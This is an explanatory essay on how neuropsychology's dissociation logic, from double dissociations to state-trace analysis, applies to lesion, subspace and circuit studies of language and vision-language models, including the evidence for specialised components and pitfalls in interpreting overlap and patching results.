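Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking for a reversed association, which they defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. In a reversed association, the two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. State-trace analysis looks for this pattern by plotting the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each condition.

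Suppose that a single quantity $r$, such as the number of working neurons, determines both scores:

$$x = f(r), \qquad y = g(r).$$

If increasing $r$ never lowers either score, the points must lie on a curve that never falls, whichever task is harder and however steeply each score declines.

In the invented scores for component C, the photograph scores in ascending order are 20, 90 and 95, and the matching name scores are 50, 70 and 95. Both rise, so one rising curve fits all three points, even though the model does better on names at one point and on photographs at another. If damage to another component, D, gave 60% on photographs and 85% on names, the name scores in order of photograph score would be 50, 85, 70 and 95. They fall between the second and third points, so no single rising curve fits all four. The photograph scores imply that damage to D leaves less of $r$ than mild damage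 to C does, but the name scores imply that it leaves more.

Two lesions alone may not be enough to rule out a single underlying quantity. The points for A and B, (40, 85) and (88, 45), fit a falling curve, which one quantity could produce if it improved performance on photographs and worsened it on names. An example is the degree to which the model relies on image tokens rather than text. The intact model's scores, (90, 90), rule this out because both are higher than B's. With real data, the departure from a single curve must also be larger than chance would produce. If damage to D had given 72% on names, the two-point difference from mild damage to C might be due to chance.

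State-trace analysis uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require comparing the sizes of two deficits. Such comparisons can mislead because a 10-point drop in comprehension and a 10-point drop in production need not reflect equal amounts of damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ran into this problem when it ablated attention heads and larger blocks of a language model one at a time and compared the damage to comprehension and production. It later withdrew its index for individual components because the data did not determine the index's scale. It also withdrew a measure of how closely the two kinds of damage were linked, because a term that both scores shared explained the result.

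A reversed association is evidence that at least two quantities differ between the conditions. These could be the states of the adapter and the word vectors, or of Plaut's two pathways, rather than the contents of two stores.

### Dissociation as ordinary evidence

Davies argues that double dissociations are still useful evidence despite these counterexamples. The counterexamples show that a double dissociation does not prove there are separate modules, but in his view neuropsychologists never relied on it as proof. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of their evidence. The counterexamples matter because they give researchers more explanations to consider.

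A single patient can sometimes provide stronger evidence than a double dissociation. After a missile injury, a man known as GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". According to the leading theory at the time, readers must convert print into sound before they can reach its meaning. "Hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty", so GR had apparently reached something of the word's meaning without its sound. Such errors were strong evidence against the theory, which did not allow for them.

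A double dissociation is much less helpful for choosing between two theories when both can explain it. Contrasts like the one between KT and WB fit the dual-route model, in which damage to either route produces one of the two deficits. They also fit the rival triangle model, in which one pathway from spelling to sound handles all kinds of words and a second pathway goes through meaning. Because the second pathway helps during learning, the direct pathway may never fully learn the irregular words, and damage to the second pathway then makes them harder to read. Researchers need other evidence to decide between the models. For example, some patients have trouble with meaning but read irregular words normally. This is difficult to explain with the triangle model, although its supporters reply that people differ in how much the direct pathway learns.

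Davies's view seems right. A two-store explanation would have to account for the scores for A and B better than an explanation with one store and two routes.

### Language deficits in damaged models

Several groups used these methods on language models in 2026. Researchers who study neural networks know exactly what they removed, can restore it, and can repeat the experiment with other components. The conclusions their results support depend largely on which lesions they chose for comparison.

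In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned five models of about a billion parameters by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix to zero. They used another model to check the answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They mainly compared attention and MLP lesions in the same model and layer, with the same fraction of weights removed.

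At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. The symptoms also differed in kind. MLP lesions led to more answers that were unclear or off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and the forms of words. To measure this, Roll and colleagues calculated the distance

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(p_k^{\text{MLP}} - p_k^{\text{att}}\right)^2},$$

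where $p_k$ is the share of answers with symptom $k$. The distance was 3.73 percentage points overall and 8.05 when they removed whole matrices.

In two models, Roll and colleagues matched lesions by how much each changed the model's next-token predictions and final activations, and the symptoms still differed. This check addresses the possible objection that removing the same fraction of an MLP matrix does more damage because the matrix is larger.

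The difference is real on average but small. A classifier tested on a model it had not seen told attention lesions from MLP lesions with 55.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The random choice of weights also mattered a great deal. In a check on 480 answers, changing this choice shifted the symptoms by 13.5 points, while one type of attention lesion differed from MLP lesions by 17.3 points on the same measure. Juola and Plunkett warned about this kind of chance variation. Roll and colleagues compared their lesions with random ones of the same size in only one model.

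A lack of symptoms is also hard to interpret. In a model with seven billion parameters, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The layer might do nothing relevant, or other layers might be able to do the same work.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used random lesions of matched size as their main comparison. They studied a dense model, OLMo, and a related mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers fine-tuned both models on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, who speak with effort and poor grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but make little sense. They ranked components by how much they contributed to this training and replaced the weights of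 the top 0.5% to 2% with random values.

These lesions lowered scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than random lesions did. In the dense model, lesions aimed at Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia ended up causing similar drops. In the expert model, the Wernicke lesions caused a faster decline. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts separate language functions more cleanly.

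But this is not a double dissociation, because the curves show only one overall score. If one set of experts matters more than the other, removing it will cause a faster decline whatever functions the two sets have. The best evidence that the deficits differ in kind is a comparison of answers to "How are you today?", which is a very small sample. Random lesions are also a weak control, because the ranking probably favours components that matter for language in general. A better control would be to lesion components that are equally important for some other task.

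*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows more clearly how much two deficits can overlap. It describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model sound like a person with aphasia. The model retells the story of Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich, and a classifier judges the result. The search ranks heads by the effect of removing each one, removes more of them until the classifier gives the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, and then restores any heads that didn't need to be removed.

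The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. The study therefore describes language functions as possible to isolate but densely entangled. The evidence for entanglement is good. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times the share expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

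The evidence for isolation is much weaker. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The models were still impaired, with a median of 4 correct short answers out of 15, compared with 8.5 before the damage. So the search seems to have found heads that matter for language in general, along with a combination that happened to produce the right symptoms in one answer. A search through many combinations can find an extreme case even if no component has the function being tested.

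The study compared its search with eight other ways of choosing lesions, but not with random lesions of the same size. It used random changes only when testing whether a lesion could be reversed. Removing the activation direction associated with the target aphasia stopped 53 of the 54 lesions from producing it, but removing a random direction stopped 50 or 51. Most of the resulting answers were garbled, so neither method restored normal language.

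### Social reasoning

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether models use the same components for theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). They looked for units that responded differently to stories that require theory of mind and to similar stories that don't. For example, one story is about a person with an outdated belief, and another is about an outdated bus schedule. They then set these units to zero, up to 1% of the total, in 20 models. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units, choosing those that had responded most similarly to the two kinds of stories rather than choosing at random.

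They tested six predictions. The estimates below come from a statistical model of accuracy, and larger numbers mean a larger drop or difference.

| Predicted effect of removing theory-of-mind units | Estimate (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| Lowers them more than the control lesion | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
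| Lowers them more than the control lesion | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| Does not lower general language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
| Lowers pragmatics scores more than general language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The control lesion caused about three-quarters as much damage as the targeted lesion, so most of the drop had little to do with theory of mind. The failed prediction was the direct test of whether the targeted lesion harmed pragmatics more than language in general. The language scores don't settle this, because their interval includes drops larger than the estimated drop in theory of mind.

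Some evidence therefore suggests that theory of mind and pragmatics share components, but little suggests that these components are separate from those for general language. Removing a set of units could also harm both abilities without any shared components, if some of the units served only theory of mind and others served only pragmatics. In further tests, the lesions had a similar effect on keeping track of objects in a story, so what the tasks share may not be specifically social.

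Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much sharper separation. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a near-identical version with a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each MLP neuron, they estimated the effect of patching in its activation from the other version:

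$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference between the two versions and also affects the answer.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations during a different task with those from the other version of the problem, and recorded the drop in accuracy:

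| Neurons chosen for | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This test compares equally large sets of neurons that matter most for different domains. It is stricter than a comparison with random lesions, because random neurons might have no effect on anything. The averages also form a crossover, so differences in difficulty can't explain them. GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the problems' vocabulary.

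Han and colleagues measured the neurons' importance at the last token before the answer, so some of them may help to produce a particular kind of answer, such as a number, rather than do the reasoning that leads to it. The replacement activations also carried information about a different answer, so they could push the model toward that answer as well as remove an ability. However, setting the activations to zero or to their average gave similar results. The experiment also does not show where the weights store the knowledge that these tasks require.

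The two studies of social reasoning may have reached different results partly because they altered different kinds of components. Han and colleagues changed individual neurons inside MLP blocks. Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed coordinates of the residual stream, which all MLP neurons write to, so their lesions could easily disrupt unrelated abilities. A model could have fairly specialised neurons and still show mostly general damage when researchers remove parts of the stream.

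## Does separation depend on which parts one chooses to look at?

A network can fail a test of separation when researchers remove neurons and pass it when they remove directions. Suppose a layer has to carry two independent signals, $v$ and $w$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that its two neurons have the activations

$$a = \frac{v+w}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{v-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

Since $a+b=\sqrt2\,v$ and $a-b=\sqrt2\,w$, a later layer gets $v$ from the sign of $a+b$ and $w$ from the sign of $a-b$. Both readouts are always correct.

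If we silence $a$ by setting it to zero, both readouts depend on $b$ alone. When $v$ and $w$ differ, $b$ is $\pm\sqrt2$ and both readouts are still correct. When $v$ and $w$ are equal, $b$ is zero and the later layer's readouts are no better than chance. Each readout is therefore correct 75% of the time. Silencing $b$ instead gives the same accuracy.

Now we instead remove the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activity along it is exactly $v$, so removing it subtracts $v/\sqrt2$ from both neurons and leaves $w/\sqrt2$ and $-w/\sqrt2$. Then $a+b$ is always zero, so $v$ is lost, but $a-b$ is still $\sqrt2\,w$.

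| Removed | $v$ correct | $w$ correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron $a$ | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron $b$ | 75% | 75% |
| Direction carrying $v$ | 50% | 100% |
| Direction carrying $w$ | 100% | 50% |

The network's computation keeps the two signals separate, since neither ever affects the readout of the other. But its neurons don't keep them separate, so someone who silenced only neurons would conclude that the network doesn't either.

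### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They take the vector $h$ of activations at one layer and learn a matrix $Q$ that rewrites it as

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,],$$

where $z_A$ should carry what function A needs, $z_B$ what function B needs, and $z_{\text{res}}$ everything else. They then set one block to zero, convert back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue.

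The result depends on which matrices are allowed. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so the blocks are groups of whole neurons. An orthogonal matrix ($Q^\top Q = I$), which is a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, allows blocks made of directions at right angles to each other. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear, so the directions can meet at other angles. Every permutation is an orthogonal matrix, and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each family contains the one before.

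Right angles matter when signals vary in strength. Suppose the directions carrying $v$ and $w$ are 60° apart. We could choose a rotation whose first block is the direction of $v$, but silencing the other block would then leave the readout of $v$ at $v + w/2$. This has the correct sign if both signals are ±1, but the wrong sign if $w$ is opposite to $v$ and more than twice as strong. No rotation avoids such interference for both signals, but a linear map that also stretches the space can recover $v$ and $w$ exactly. Separating nearly parallel directions requires extreme stretching, which also magnifies noise, so Saha and colleagues limit the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest.

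They measure success with a double dissociation index,

$$\text{DDI} = \max\!\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big),$$

where $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy lost on the function that a block should carry and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ the accuracy lost on the other function. In the two-neuron example, the index is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ for neurons and $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for directions. It can't reach 1 there because guessing is right half the time.

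The main experiment used recurrent networks, which update the same 256 units at every time step. Each network learned 11 tasks from psychology and neuroscience. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that should have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained $Q$ so that a linear readout could perform the first task from $z_A$ and the second from $z_B$.

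Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from such figures that tanh networks are not modular. In the tanh networks, the index was 0.00 when Saha and colleagues assigned units by how much they varied in each task, 0.08 for the best permutation they could find, 0.37 for rotations, and 0.47 for linear maps. In the softplus networks, it was 0.59 for units, 0.73 for rotations, and 0.70 for linear maps.

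A response counts as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, so a random response is correct one time in five. A lesion that reduces performance on one task to chance and spares the other would score a little under 0.8. By that standard, the softplus networks separate the two tasks almost completely, while the tanh networks separate them only partly, even under the best linear map.

A second experiment shows why the difference between rotations and linear maps matters. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Linear maps gave these average accuracies:

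| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index calculated from these averages is $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.28$, out of a maximum of about 0.37. The last row shows that both decisions also depend on activity outside the two subspaces.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. Each direction explained about three-quarters of the variation in strength. Removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network didn't need that direction even though the information could be decoded from it.

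### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible search for two separate subspaces may find them even if the network doesn't use them. Some choices in the recurrent-network experiments favour success. Saha and colleagues saved a version of $Q$ every 100 training rounds and kept the one with the largest selective drops in accuracy on a rough offline measure. They also started the search for a linear map from the best rotation. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the highest score among all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried.

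Their controls address much of this worry. They measured the final lesions on 500 new trials per task. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps scored 0.26 on average in this comparison, while random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, on two tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index there was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks.

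Saha and colleagues don't report testing untrained networks, which would show whether learning produced the separation. Even before training, motion and colour evidence enter the network through different inputs, and so along different directions. Removing the colour subspace at every time step may only stop colour evidence from entering the network, much as cutting a vision-language model's adapter keeps photographs out. Shuffling the answers doesn't rule this out, because it also destroys the relation between answers and inputs.

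The evidence from vision and language models is weaker, because it comes mainly from retrieving similar items. For images, Saha and colleagues wanted one subspace for content (the objects and their layout) and another for style (such as texture and colours). They made stylised versions of photographs and trained $Q$ with a contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x), z_A(x^+))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z_A(x), z_A(x_j^-))/\tau)},$$

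where $x^+$ has the same content as $x$, the $x_j^-$ are comparison images, sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. A matching loss does the same for style. The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image they found the nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style or its content.

In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style subspace were 1.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace when $Q$ was a permutation. The ratio was 7.2 for rotations and 16.1 for linear maps. The equivalent ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. With random labels, both ratios were close to 1. ResNets, an older family of image networks, showed little separation even with linear maps.

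For language, one subspace was meant to capture grammatical structure and the other meaning. Saha and colleagues scored each by how much better it was than the other at finding the right kind of match, as a fraction of its own retrieval score. In GPT-2 XL, the structure and meaning scores for the single closest match were both 0.00 under permutations, 0.85 and 0.48 under rotations, and 0.95 and 0.79 under linear maps. They did not remove the grammar subspace to see whether GPT-2 XL would write ungrammatical sentences that still made sense. A good retrieval score, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information. An untrained network would also be a useful comparison, because images in one style share colours and textures that even random filters might detect.

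Even an intervention can mislead if researchers choose the subspace for the size of its effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace to patch from one input's run into another's. On the CausalGym benchmark, patching these learned subspaces typically scores two to three times as high as patching the entire state.

Patching part of the activations can change the output more than patching all of them, because the remaining part may change the output in the opposite direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $g$ the sensitivity of the output to each activation. To a first approximation, patching everything changes the output by $g\cdot\Delta$, and patching only along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. If $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$, patching everything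 changes the output by 1, while patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ changes it by about 1.21.

If instead $g=(0,1)$, the output does not depend on the difference between the inputs. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still gives 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this illusion, in which a patch activates a dormant pathway that the original inputs do not affect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect of patching the whole state.

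This problem does not directly apply to Saha and colleagues, who removed subspaces instead of swapping them and trained each one to be sufficient for its task. But they chose among saved versions in a way that favored large effects, so it would be worth checking whether they get the same result when they choose by training loss alone.

Another safeguard is to search without specifying which functions to separate. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for a rotation of the representation space and a division into blocks, choosing both so that each activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. The method relies on a variable taking only one value at a time. For example, the subject of a sentence can be Alice or Bob, but not both. Activations should therefore form tight clusters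 in a block that holds one variable, and spread over all the combinations of values in a block that mixes two.

Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on prompts that conflict with what a model knows. One prompt says that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then starts the same sentence again. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed such prompts about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then ran the model with an invented name in both sentences, about which it knew nothing, and patched one block of 256 of the 1,536 dimensions from that run into the original. With this patch, the model followed the prompt every time. They also patched the same block from a run with the invented name only in the first sentence, which should break the link to the prompt's claim. This did not make the model use its own knowledge more often. A different block, of 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt. Blocks in the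 baseline divisions tended to affect both the use of the prompt and the use of the model's own knowledge.

This is stronger evidence that the separation is a property of the model, because the search never used the distinction between the two sources of answers. But it concerns access to information rather than storage, because the blocks carry activations, not the weights that store the facts. Huang and Hahn also caution that the detailed circuits are unknown.

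### What makes some coordinates special?

Writing a layer's activations as $z$ instead of $h$ changes only how we describe them. $Q$ is invertible, so we can translate every state and every lesion from one description into the other. For example, removing the direction that carries $v$ is the same as subtracting $v/\sqrt2$ from both neurons.

The claim that some rotation separates two functions can be false, as it was for motion and colour, so it is more than a redescription. It can also be true when no groups of neurons separate the two functions. The more kinds of map we allow, the less the claim rules out. A proof shows that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can fit any algorithm to a network, so a claim that allows them rules out almost nothing.

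Some coordinates still matter more than others to the network's computation, partly because an element-wise non-linearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose each of our two neurons passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When $v=-1$, the pair $(a,b)$ is either $(0,-\sqrt2)$ or $(-\sqrt2,0)$, depending on $w$. Both become $(0,0)$, so $w$ is lost. If one neuron had carried $v$ and the other $w$, all four combinations would have remained distinct.

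Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's behaviour exactly as it was. An MLP block computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$, leaving out the biases. If $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons with a permutation $P$ makes no difference:

$$W_2P^\top\,\phi(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\phi(W_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x).$$

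A general rotation does not pass through $\phi$ in this way, so it changes what the block computes. But in a network that uses RMSNorm, a common kind of normalisation, we can rotate the whole residual stream and keep the outputs identical. We first fold the normalisation's learned scales into the neighbouring weights, then rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it. This works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, which rotation does not affect.

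So it can be meaningful to say that an MLP neuron specialises in social reasoning, whereas a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status in the computation. This is another reason Han and colleagues' lesions are easier to interpret than those of Tsvilodub and colleagues.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls coordinates that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and notes that they encourage features to line up with neurons but don't guarantee it. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested this influence by changing only the activation function of networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. One version applied tanh to each neuron. The other applied it to the length of the whole vector,

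$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

which treats all directions alike. Activations tended to form discrete clusters organised around the neurons' axes in the first version but stayed continuous in the second. At least some specialised neurons may therefore reflect the choice of activation function more than the task.

Limits on activity can have a similar effect. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that neurons specialise when their activity cannot be negative and uses energy. We can check this with $v$ and $w$, taking energy to be the square of activity. A neuron that carries $v$ alone needs 1 added to stay non-negative, so its activity is 0 or 2 and its average energy is 2. A neuron that carries the mixture $(v+w)/\sqrt2$ can fall to $-\sqrt2$, so it needs $\sqrt2$ added, and its average energy is 3,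 which is 50% more.

The extra penalty arises because both signals can reach their extremes together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that specialisation depends on how widely the combinations of signals spread, not on whether the signals are statistically independent. This may partly explain why the softplus networks, whose units can't go below zero, had more specialised units than the tanh networks. However, Saha and colleagues don't mention a penalty on activity in training, so only one of the two conditions clearly held.

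Some directions also have a special role because later layers read them. In the two-neuron example, the directions of $v$ and $w$ matter because the readouts use $a+b$ and $a-b$. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar effect in small transformers that had learned to track nested brackets. Among networks that shared the same fixed output weights, a vector that shifted one network's estimate of nesting depth worked equally well in the others, apparently because the shared weights fixed its direction. Vectors for features whose directions the output weights did not fix transferred poorly.

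McCann's main claim is that networks trained from different starting points compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a rotation. The evidence comes from the bracket networks and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions, on one network and applied it to another. In most layers of Pythia-70m, the transferred autoencoder did worse than always predicting the average activation. After a single rotation fitted to one batch of activations, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked like random ones, as expected if the architecture favours no particular axes of the stream.

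If this is right, a separation claim about numbered coordinates of the residual stream should not replicate in a second network, but a claim about subspaces could. The recovery after rotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the bracket networks random noise with the right mean and covariance already scored 94% to 98%. A high score therefore does not show that the same features are present. A better test is whether each learned feature responds to the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between these responses rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so the networks have something in common but are far from identical.

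*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that individual neurons' responses also match across separately trained networks more closely than expected by chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concluded that the choice of axes matters, but that no unique set is needed to reach the same accuracy.

Networks with similar activations may not use the same components for the same work. McCann aligned the bracket networks' weights as closely as possible by rotating the stream and reordering heads and neurons. The effects of removing attention heads and MLP blocks from one network then predicted the effects in another only moderately well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Theus and colleagues had more success with a different test. After a similar alignment, they averaged the weights of two separately trained GPT-2 models with little loss of performance.

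## Do vision-language models keep what they see apart from what they read?

A vision-language model separates pictures from words partly by design, because only pictures pass through the image encoder and the adapter. PaliGemma-3B, for example, turns each photograph into 1,024 image tokens this way. The language model, also called the decoder, then uses the same attention heads and MLP blocks for image tokens and words, so researchers have to look for any further separation.

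A language model can process images even if none of its weights were trained on them. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) combined each of three image encoders with each of three language models and trained only the adapters between them. A judging model gave the nine combinations' image descriptions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the ready-made Qwen2-VL-7B. The language models in these combinations can't contain a separate store of facts learned from photographs, because their weights never changed. But many developers also train the language model on images, which could create separate components.

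### Two circuits for the same task

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when researchers neutralise the rest. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues searched for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They prepared five tasks, each in text and image form: counting objects, arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting task, the model gets either a list of words such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of those objects, and must count the trees. Each prompt has three parts: the data (the list or the picture), the question, and the last token, after which the answer begins.

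The direct way to measure a component's importance is to patch in its activation from a prompt with a different answer and see how the output changes. Doing this for every attention head and MLP neuron at every token would take too many runs, so Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, as Han and colleagues did for MLP neurons. Because the gradient can vary a lot between inputs, they averaged it over five inputs spaced between the two prompts.

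They then let only the highest-scoring components run normally and gave all the others their activations from the other prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{none}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{none}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer, and $L_{\text{none}}$ is its value when no component runs normally. If the full model gives 6, the circuit 4 and the fully patched model −4, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. For each task and form, they took the smallest circuit that exceeded 80%. The text circuits contained between 1% and 20% of all components, and the image circuits between 3% and 20%.

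To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in at least one. Call this ratio $J$. Large circuits overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 20% of the components, for instance, have about 4% in common out of 36%, so $J$ is already 0.11. The correction for chance is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical circuits. The average was about 18%. At the data tokens the overlap was close to zero, at the question it was 12%, and at the last token 38%. The 12% is surprising because the model reads nearly the same question in both forms.

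These percentages make the circuits look more distinct than they are. Two equally large circuits with a ratio of 0.18 share about 30% of their components. If the circuits differ in size, the ratio can't reach 1. Qwen2-VL's circuits for factual recall contained 2% of the model's components for text and 8% for images, so the ratio would have been only 0.25 even if the image circuit had included the entire text circuit.

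### Swapping parts of the circuits

Low overlap between the image and text circuits suggests that the model uses different computations for pictures and text. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts of the two circuits. On text prompts, they kept the text circuit's components at the data tokens and the last token but used the image circuit's components at the question tokens. They did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores. The swap changes only which components run normally, and no activations pass between image and text prompts. On their scale, 0 is the result with random components in the exchanged part, and 1 is the result with the original circuit.

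Swapping the question parts or the last-token parts had little effect, but swapping the data parts lowered faithfulness to the random level. So the components that process the question after a picture can also process it after a text, even though the two lists overlap little.

Two circuits can have few neurons in common even when they are part of the same mechanism, if the network has spare capacity. Suppose that 100 neurons all help to pass on what the question asks, whichever form the data takes, and that any 30 of them are enough to reach the 80% threshold. Small differences in the scores then decide which 30 each circuit includes. By chance, the two circuits will share nine neurons on average, out of 51 that appear in at least one of them, a ratio of 0.18. Someone who looked only at this overlap would wrongly infer two mechanisms, because both circuits are drawn from the same 100 interchangeable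 neurons.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the attention heads for counting in images and counting in text did not overlap at all in 73.58% of cases, and concludes that the model in effect runs two sub-programs with no shared circuit for counting. That may be true of the model it examined, but this lack of overlap doesn't establish it. In the three models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the image and text counting circuits also overlapped little, yet their question parts and last-token parts were interchangeable.

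High overlap can mislead too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different text tasks, using 10% of the components. In Gemma-2 models, a method similar to the attribution method above gave overlap ratios between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying a sentence's indirect object were identical. With another method, the average ratio fell from about 0.38 to almost zero when a stricter setting made the circuits smaller. An overlap score therefore partly reflects the method used to select the components, and more than one circuit can pass the same faithfulness test.

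The evidence for separation is much stronger at the data tokens, where the overlap and swap results agree. But this separation is in how the model processes information, and both routes could still lead to a single stored record of each fact.

How separate the routes look also depends on the size of the components being scored. Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP blocks and found that Gemma-3-12B relies on early blocks at the entity's tokens and middle-to-late blocks at the last token for both names and pictures. For single heads and neurons, the same model showed almost no overlap at the data tokens. Both findings can be right if names and pictures use different neurons inside the same blocks.

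### Back-patching

All three models usually did better with text. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counted correctly in 89.3% of text prompts and 73.4% of image prompts. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause in the data tokens, because the circuits differed in function there. They compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer, and the similarity rose with depth. It became high only after much of the relevant information had already passed from the image tokens to later parts of the prompt.

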